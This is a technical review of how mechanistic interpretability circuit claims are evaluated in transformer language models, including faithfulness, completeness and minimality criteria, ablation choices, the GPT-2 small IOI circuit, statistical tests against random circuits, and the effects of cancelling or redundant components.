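# How neural circuit explanations can pass their tests and still be wrong

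## Circuits, ablation and the three criteria

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Researchers often present their findings as a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim carries out a particular task. Many of them hope such findings will help people detect and control harmful behaviour in AI systems, so it matters whether a circuit claim is true.

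The usual tests for such a claim are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed them for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers still use them on much larger models, under several definitions. All three involve disabling parts of the model and measuring the effect on its output, so they make sense only once it is clear what the parts are and what disabling one means.

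### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most language models since. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and these are the components that most circuit research deals with. A component does not overwrite the vector at a token's position. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so what travels up the stack is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum after layer $\ell$ in roughly this form:

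$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the vectors that each layer's heads and MLP added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next.

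Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. They also showed that the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs, so a researcher can treat each head as a separate unit. An MLP transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. So if the right answer to a prompt depends on a name ten tokens back, at least one attention head has to copy information about that name forward.

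Since every component takes its input from the same sum and adds its output to it, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. The natural picture of the model is therefore a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes or some of the edges. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, plus 12 MLPs. Head 6 of layer 9 is written 9.6, counting from zero. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, while other researchers work with whole layers, single neurons or learned features. Barez and colleagues count this variation among the reasons why results from different studies are hard to compare.

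### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

To test how well 26 heads do without the other 118, researchers have to replace each of the 118 outputs with some value, because later components take the whole sum as their input. Ablation, or knockout, means replacing a component's output with a value that no longer carries information about the task. There are three common choices of value.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the component's average output as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what stays the same. If a head always outputs a name, but a different one each time, the average keeps the information that the output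 is a name but loses which name it is. However, the average may be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that all lie on a circle, where the mean is at the centre, away from every one of them. Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's actual outputs from many other prompts, one at a time. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many replacements, and the two can give different results.

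Resample ablation is one use of a more general technique, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching reveals only what differs between the prompts, so it would miss a component that only detects that the sentence is in English. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that the results do not extend to prompts outside the distribution tested.

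The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If an output needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no visible effect because the other still works. A researcher who only removes components one at a time can therefore miss both members of a redundant pair.

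All of this requires a measure of how well the model does. The standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the other common metrics, partly because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't affect it, and partly because contributions to the residual stream have nearly additive effects on it. But a patch that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like an improvement.

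### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues chose the task of indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

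A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names in the sentence, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads implement this procedure and sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
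| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, where the induction heads pick it up |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by a different route, through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
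| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Move the name to the output when the regular name movers are ablated |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. The first three classes together detect the duplicate, the S-inhibition heads remove it, and the name movers produce the output. The negative and backup heads are not part of the three-step procedure. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. They found the backup heads only because ablating all three name movers at once did so little damage.

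They traced the circuit backwards from the output by path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced output reaches only chosen later components. They then ran separate experiments on what each candidate head does. For the name movers, for instance, they took the vector at a name's position, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the top five logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

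Their work on the S-inhibition heads was more surprising. These heads could steer the name movers away from the token John or from the position where John first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in activations from sentences with altered names or word order, and found that position mattered more. With $S_{pos}$ equal to 1 for the original position signal and $-1$ for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ equal to 1, 0 or $-1$ for an original, unrelated or inverted name signal, the logit difference was about $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$. "Drop any name that occurs twice" is therefore a fairly loose description of what happens, since it would fit a model that used only the name signal just as well.

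The circuit consists of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested it. They knew that the MLPs mattered, because knocking out all but the first turned the logit difference negative ($-1.1$). So "26 heads perform the task" means that 26 heads perform it with the help of all 12 MLPs.

### The three criteria

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ (here, every other head) is ablated, and $F(M)$ the average logit difference of the intact model. For a set $K$ of components from the circuit, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ ablated as well, and $M \setminus K$ is the whole model with only $K$ ablated.

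Faithfulness requires that the circuit alone perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. This sounds like the whole of what one could want, and Wang and colleagues used a toy example to show that it isn't. Imagine a model with two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running side by side. The model gives the right answer if either of them does, i.e. it joins them by OR. Someone who has found only $C_1$ can ablate everything else, see the task performed perfectly, and report a faithful circuit. Yet half of what the model uses is missing from the explanation.

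Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small for every subset $K$ of $C$, so that circuit and model stay alike when both suffer the same damage. In the toy example, let $K$ be all of $C_1$. The claimed circuit is now empty and can't do anything, but the model still has $C_2$ and answers correctly. The gap is large and the circuit fails.

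A circuit could of course pass both tests by including half the model. Minimality requires that for every component $v$ in $C$ there be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the toy model the correct circuit is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, and removing a single component from $C_1$ changes nothing, since $C_2$ still delivers the answer. Every component would look superfluous. If one first removes $C_2$, though, the same component turns out to be indispensable.

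Completeness has to hold for every subset $K$ of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice a researcher can refute completeness but not establish it. Minimality needs only one suitable $K$ per component, and the researcher chooses it, so a component counts even if it matters only under some odd combination of ablations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) removes this choice by testing minimality without $K$. It ablates each circuit component on its own and requires a drop above a set threshold. However, a test of this kind would reject every component in the OR example.

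### How the original circuit scored

With the 26 heads alone, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. That is good by the field's current standards; Barez and colleagues say circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. But the 87% was measured with one particular ablation. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names in place of two, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines how much such scores depend on the choice of ablation.

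To test completeness, Wang and colleagues looked for damaging subsets in three ways. The gaps between circuit and model were small when they removed ten random subsets, and also when they removed one whole class of heads at a time. They then ran a greedy search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap. This found gaps of up to 3.09, about as much as the entire circuit achieves when undamaged. One of these sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The sets mixed heads from different classes in ways that they could not interpret, so the search showed that the circuit was incomplete but did not identify what was missing.

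On minimality, every head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, given a suitable $K$. This result is weak for some heads. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 met the threshold only after the name movers and the negative heads were ablated. That ablation had already reduced the circuit's logit difference to 0.45, and removing one more head lowered it to 0.41.

Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads and without some of the weaker duplicate token and induction heads, which left 13 heads, half the original number. They called its faithfulness comparable to the full circuit's, but its gap from the model was only 0.1, while the full circuit's was 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is better, even though it omits heads that the experiments had shown to be active. The naive circuit did clearly worse on completeness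 when the test used random subsets or whole classes of heads, but under the greedy search both circuits failed about equally badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that the full circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

### The same words with other formulas

Later researchers kept the three terms but often changed what they measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by how far the circuit's whole output distribution departs from the model's, completeness by the accuracy that remains once the circuit is removed, and minimality by the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) likewise scores completeness by how far the probability of the right token falls when the circuit is ablated. In the original scheme, this corresponds to a single choice of subset, $K = C$. The test is useful, since it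 would have exposed the missing half of the OR example, but it doesn't cover the millions of smaller subsets, where the IOI circuit failed.

The weaker test does catch some incomplete circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, a small circuit reproduced the model's prediction for some prompts, but ablating that circuit left much of the right token's probability intact, apparently because other pathways supported the same token. Circuits can also do well on this test in models much larger than GPT-2 small. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from a few examples in the prompt. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, 189 heads on their own did at least as well as the intact model on arbitrary labels, and removing those heads hurt performance as much as removing every head. Readers therefore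 need to check which formula a report used before concluding much from its claim that a circuit is "complete".

### Three claims about one circuit

Saying that a circuit performs IOI can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, so that running it alone produces the right name. A stronger claim is that these components are the ones the intact model uses. The strongest, mechanistic correctness, is that the components do the computations attributed to them in the algorithmic account, e.g. that the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the repeated name.

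Faithfulness directly tests only whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. On this same task in GPT-2 small, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an automatically discovered circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.89 and 1.00 that shares no heads with the one Wang and colleagues described. Most of it consists of MLPs, which they had left out of their search. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score can even be the one that matches the intact model less well. Completeness and minimality go further, since they are meant to check whether the circuit has the right components, but they compare only final outputs, under ablations that never occur when the model runs normally.

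None of the three formulas tests the algorithmic account, because $F$ depends only on which components are in the set. If we relabeled the name movers as duplicate token heads, or replaced the three-step procedure with nonsense, every score would stay the same. Rai and colleagues similarly separate localization (which components are responsible) from interpretation (how they do it), and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires an explanation to have both a "where" and a "what". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, which is a much stricter definition than $|F(M) - F(C)|$.

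Evidence for the account therefore has to come from elsewhere. One method, causal scrubbing, tests the account directly. The researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, chosen so that the swap shouldn't change the output if the account is true. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* gives the example of a node that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If it does, swapping in its activation from a different even number should leave the output unchanged.

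Wang and colleagues relied on the experiments with individual heads and on the prediction that, if the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should make it less accurate. They inserted remarks such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more, as a control, did no harm. This is decent evidence that detecting duplicates plays a part, although Wang and colleagues conceded that one could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences they had used to work out what those heads do.

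## Oversized circuits and how to test for surplus parts

Suppose a researcher presents all of GPT-2 small, every head and every MLP, as the circuit for IOI. Then $C = M$, and for every set $K$ of components

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = |F(M) - F(M)| = 0$$

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| = |F(M \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| = 0$$

The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself, so it beats the 26-head circuit on both criteria, but it explains nothing. A researcher can therefore always fix a circuit's bad scores by adding enough components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* credits Lee Sharkey with this point and with suggesting that ideal circuits are those that can't be simplified further without losing some faithfulness or completeness. Only a minimality requirement or a size limit prevents the whole model from passing.

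### How little minimality asks

Minimality is a weak test because a component passes if the analyst can find one suitable set $K$ of other components, and in a circuit of 26 heads each head has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) possible sets. Wang and colleagues usually used the rest of the head's own class as $K$, but in some cases they had to choose more carefully. They scored induction head 5.8, for example, after ablating both negative name movers.

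The threshold was also low, since 1% of 3.56 is about 0.036 logits, which changes the odds between the two names by less than 4%. The formula takes an absolute value, so a change in either direction counts. Name mover 9.6 passed because ablating it, with the other two name movers already removed, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which means the circuit did better without it in that setting.

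Even the whole model might pass the test. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has roughly $10^{43}$ candidate sets $K$ drawn from the other heads, and most heads could probably move the score by 0.036 under at least one of those sets.

Wang and colleagues concluded from their minimality scores that their circuit included no irrelevant heads. That would follow if irrelevant heads moved the score by less than 1%, but the study had no baseline for how much an irrelevant head moves it. They also chose the eight backup heads with a 2% cutoff that they called arbitrary, and noted that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The circuit's total of 26 heads therefore depends partly on that cutoff.

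### Testing six circuits against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing reference point. They treated each circuit as a set of edges and ran statistical tests on six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. Two came from toy models: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two were GPT-2 small's IOI and Greater-Than circuits. The Greater-Than task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

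Their equivalence test compares circuit and model one prompt at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the model's. If the two are equivalent, each should come out ahead about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

and a circuit fails if the data reject it. The IOI circuit came out ahead on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%, so all four failed. The test ignores the size of each win. A circuit that falls slightly short on nearly every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

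The independence test checks whether the rest of the model still has information about the task after the circuit is removed. If the circuit performs the whole task, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the intact model's score on that prompt. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two lists of scores with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. They then shuffled one list many times and counted how often the shuffled scores gave a higher value. The induction circuit passed, with a higher value in 67% of shuffles. The IOI and docstring circuits failed at 1%, as did the Greater-Than circuit at close to zero.

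A circuit passes both of these tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a small or noisy sample makes a pass more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The induction data consisted of 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass may be weaker evidence than it looks. The tests also don't penalize surplus parts.

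The minimality test does. For each edge $e$ in the circuit, it starts from the average change in score when that edge alone is gone:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|$$

Here $s$ is the task score on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. It is hard to know how large $\delta$ would be for a useless edge, since the purpose of the test is to find the useless edges. Shi and colleagues therefore added edges that were presumably useless. They "inflated" the circuit with a random path from input to output, removed one of the added edges, and recorded the change. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge under test has a larger effect than removing over 90% of the presumably useless edges. If they reject this hypothesis, they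 count the edge as surplus. A circuit fails if it has even one surplus edge, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

This replaces the arbitrary 1% with a measured threshold, and the analyst no longer chooses $K$. But it assumes that a random path does nothing useful, which may not always be true.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two circuits) | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
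| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear. Shi and colleagues say in their main text that the circuit passes minimality, but in their appendix they say it fails, with fewer than half of its edges significantly different from the reference. They also mention that the reference edges for this circuit all had effects of nearly zero, so an edge can pass the test with almost no effect.

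To measure the surplus, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits one after another, starting with those that mattered least. The Greater-Than circuit, already a simplified version of the circuit that its discoverers had published, lost about half its edges and remained as faithful as before. The IOI circuit could lose about a fifth. Its faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

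### What beating a random circuit shows

Shi and colleagues also tested whether each circuit was more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size, which they call a test of sufficiency. For each size, they drew 100 random circuits, building each one by adding random paths from input to output until it had the required number of edges. A circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random ones, with statistical confidence. Using larger random circuits makes the test harder.

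The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which had failed every other test, beat random circuits with 90% of them. Some arithmetic makes this second result less surprising. Suppose the task depends on 50 essential edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. It then contains all 50 with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so nearly every random circuit is missing at least one essential edge. (Random paths don't pick edges independently, so this is only a rough guide.) A candidate that contains the 50 edges will beat almost all the random circuits, even if it also contains another 50 edges that do nothing. The result is good evidence that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits contain many or all of the right parts, but it is no evidence against surplus, and about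 half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit were surplus.

Random baselines for removal gave less clear results. Removing any of the four circuits hurt performance more than removing random edges from outside the circuit. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this still held for three circuits but not for docstring. Oddly, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model with resample ablation, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. Baselines have since become easier to run, and the *CircuitKIT* software library includes matched baselines alongside six other diagnostics.

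### Circuits too large to read

All of these circuits consist of heads and MLPs. Many researchers now prefer smaller units, because a single head or neuron often does several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a component's output as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has one recognizable meaning, but there are a great many features.

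Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, built circuits from such features to study sentences that are ambiguous at first. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop makes the song the thing he knew, while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. A comma or "was" separates the readings of "After the politician signed the bill" in the same way. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They worked out by hand the meaning of each of the resulting features, 155 for the guitarist type of sentence and 65 for the politician type.

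They measured faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every feature ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the answer as strongly as the model does, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing at all. The 155 features scored 0.20. The 65 features scored 3.48, a preference more than three times as strong as the model's, probably because the circuit left out many features that push the other way. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, circuits of 179 and 182 features scored 0.07 and 0.23.

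Circuits needed many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m, and thousands in Gemma-2-2b, to score close to 1. Hanna and Mueller judged that too many to annotate by hand, and the automatic labelling they tried tended to overlook grammar. These counts are also too low, because they included all the features in the earliest layers in each circuit without counting them.

So Hanna and Mueller had to choose between a readable circuit and a faithful one, and they chose the readable one. When they turned the labelled features up or down, Pythia-70m's preferred reading reversed, while doing the same to random features had no such effect, so the labelled features evidently matter. But finding influential features is weaker than finding a circuit that performs the task, and Hanna and Mueller say that they had not annotated the full mechanism.

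### Scoring a whole range of sizes

If faithfulness depends this much on size, one remedy is to report it at many sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, does this for methods that discover circuits automatically. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A method supplies either one circuit for each of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, or a ranking of edges from which the benchmark builds circuits of those sizes (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). To compare circuits made of different units, MIB measures them all in edges, counting a node as all its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a small fraction of them.

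The benchmark then plots $f$ against size and summarizes the curve in two ways. With $k$ as the proportion of edges kept, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes them as

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits for doing the task well, even if they outperform the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalizes any departure from the model, and 0 is a perfect score. CMD is more relevant for judging an explanation.

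This removes the trivial pass, because every ranking reaches $f = 1$ once it includes the whole model and no method gains an advantage from doing so. A method also can't hide a bad small circuit by reporting only a large one. Random rankings, which Arad and colleagues included as a control, had CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75. A curve that stayed at zero until half the edges were included and then rose in a straight line to 1 would score 0.75, so random halves of these models apparently can barely do the task. The best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03 on IOI, depending on the model. One of the strongest entries removed unreliable parts directly by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign across resamples of the training data.

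However, small circuits barely affect the score. In the sum that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives to approximate each integral, the circuit with half the edges accounts for 40% of the result, while the circuit with 1% of the edges accounts for less than 1%. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues object to this weighting in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026). They compare two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, and both CPR and CMD favour the one that recovers the behaviour late and then overshoots. They propose plotting size on a logarithmic scale, which favours the ranking that recovers the behaviour early.

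They also add a measure they call "net", which is the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage it does to other tasks. This catches a different kind of surplus, general-purpose components. A circuit full of them looks very necessary when one removes it, but so would anything else whose removal breaks the model.

Scores on the benchmark have kept improving. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) covered all 12 of the benchmark's task-model pairs. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues beat that paper's released circuits on CMD with a single untuned run.

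These scores are for methods, though, so they are little help in judging a particular circuit. You can't tell from them which of the nine circuits is *the* circuit, or whether a given one contains parts it could do without. The two scores may also describe different circuits. For example, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. If the average of $f$ is 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20, so the two numbers must come from different sets of circuits.

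### When the computation really is spread out

A good circuit can still be large. Shi and colleagues use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the idea that models perform tasks with small subnetworks, and it may be false for some tasks. If a model spreads a computation over a thousand features, the correct circuit has a thousand features, and a size limit would force researchers to report something false. Minimality is a fairer requirement because it allows a circuit of any size as long as every part contributes.

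The benchmark suggests that tasks differ a lot in this respect. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD on IOI was 0.01. At that score, the circuit with a tenth of the edges can't be off by more than about 0.2, so a small part of the model does seem to be enough. On the harder set of school science questions, the best CMD for the same model was 0.18. Answering those questions may take much more of the model, or the discovery methods may be worse at finding the relevant parts, and CMD can't distinguish between these explanations.

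How large a circuit looks also depends on the unit used to measure it. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues report the circuit's share of pairs of head and token position, which is only 1.1%. The thousands of features in Gemma-2-2b might mean that the computation is truly spread out, or that these features are a poor way of dividing it up. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues for ordinary neurons as a unit that yields small circuits.

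The most informative check for a given circuit in given units is probably to remove the least important edges first and track faithfulness, as Shi and colleagues did for Greater-Than. If faithfulness drops from the start, the circuit has to be that large. If it stays flat until half the edges are gone, as it did there, much of the circuit appears to be surplus. This isn't certain, though, because some of the removable edges may be redundant ones that the intact model uses, as in the OR example.

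## Components that cancel out and components that back each other up

A researcher who removes components one at a time can miss redundant ones, as in the OR example. This method also makes components that cancel each other out look essential, because removing either one does damage even though the pair contributes nothing.

### Two constants that cancel

Niels and Iván built a very simple case of cancellation in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post they wrote during a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24. In their toy model, component A solves the task on its own. Two other components output the constants +1 and −1 on every prompt, and the model adds everything up:

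$$\text{output} = A + 1 - 1$$

The output is correct and the score is 1 when both constants are present or both are absent, but the output is completely wrong and the score is 0 when only one is present. The circuits perform as follows under zero ablation.

| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, +1, −1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
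| {A, −1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| {A, +1} | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| {+1, −1} | 0 | No | No | No |

The full circuit passes all three criteria although two of its three components achieve nothing. It passes minimality because removing any one component lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The circuit {A, −1} passes minimality because removing −1 changes the score a lot, even though the change is an improvement. It fails completeness, which one would normally expect to fix by adding something. Adding +1 would make it complete, but so would removing −1. Removal can work because completeness has to hold for every set $K$, including the empty one, and when $K$ is empty the formula is the same as faithfulness. A researcher therefore can't tell from a bad completeness score whether the circuit has too few parts or too many.

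Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Suppose we merge +1 and −1 into a single component O, which always outputs 0. Removing O changes nothing, so {A, O} fails minimality. Splitting O in two makes the circuit minimal, even though the computation is the same. Niels and Iván point out that one would expect the reverse, since a finer division should offer more things to remove. They also try a graph with an extra component Σ, which adds the two constants and passes on the sum. They treat Σ as superfluous because removing it alone has no effect. But it would pass under the formula that Wang and colleagues proposed, because once −1 is removed ($K = \{-1\}$), removing Σ as well repairs the output. So a researcher who ablates whole layers and one who ablates single heads could disagree about whether the same mechanism contains surplus parts.

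### A pair that survives mean ablation

The example above relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation leaves both components unchanged, because the average of a constant is the constant itself. Neither component then matters under any choice of $K$, and {A} is the only circuit that passes all three criteria.

A small change brings the problem back. The following is an illustration, not something anyone has found in a trained model. Let A be +1 or −1, and let the right answer be its sign. Let $z$ be +2 or −2, independent of A, with both values equally likely. One component outputs $z$ and another outputs $-z$:

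$$\text{output} = A + z - z$$

The intact model is right 100% of the time. The average of $z$ is 0, so mean-ablating the first z-component leaves $A - z$. Since $z$ is larger than A, the sign depends only on $z$, and accuracy falls to 50%. Ablating both z-components leaves A and restores accuracy to 100%. Again, {A, z, −z} and {A} both pass all three criteria.

This works only if the score is accuracy, because the errors would cancel across prompts in an average logit difference. Under resample ablation, the result also depends on where the replacement values come from. If one z-component is replaced with its value from a random other prompt, the new value matches the original half the time, so accuracy is 75%. Replacing both components with values from the same prompt doesn't change accuracy, but if the two values come from different prompts, accuracy is again 75%. In that case {A} looks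 unfaithful, even though A alone determines the answer in the intact model.

### Stricter kinds of minimality

Detecting such a pair requires removing both components together. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality, all of which require the circuit to pass some yes-or-no test of faithfulness.

| Kind | Further requirement | Does {A, z, −z} qualify? |
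|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks faithfulness | Yes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks faithfulness | Yes |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks faithfulness | No |
| Cardinally minimal | The model contains no smaller faithful circuit | No |

Their own example uses logic instead of arithmetic. A network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ combines six components by XOR and always outputs $x_2$. One component already equals $x_2$, and two others both equal $x_1$, so they cancel. Those three components form a locally minimal circuit because removing any one of them breaks it, but the two copies of $x_1$ can be removed together. Subset minimality is the weakest of the four requirements that rules this out. Cardinal minimality is stricter. In the same network, a component equal to $x_1$ and another equal to $x_1 \oplus x_2$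 jointly produce $x_2$. Neither can be removed, so the pair is subset-minimal, but it is not cardinally minimal because the component that equals $x_2$ is enough by itself.

Subset minimality is strict enough to catch cancelling parts, but this strictness is also a serious drawback because it rules out redundant parts that the model really uses. In the OR example, the correct answer contains both of the identical circuits. Either one can be removed without any loss of faithfulness, so the correct answer isn't subset-minimal.

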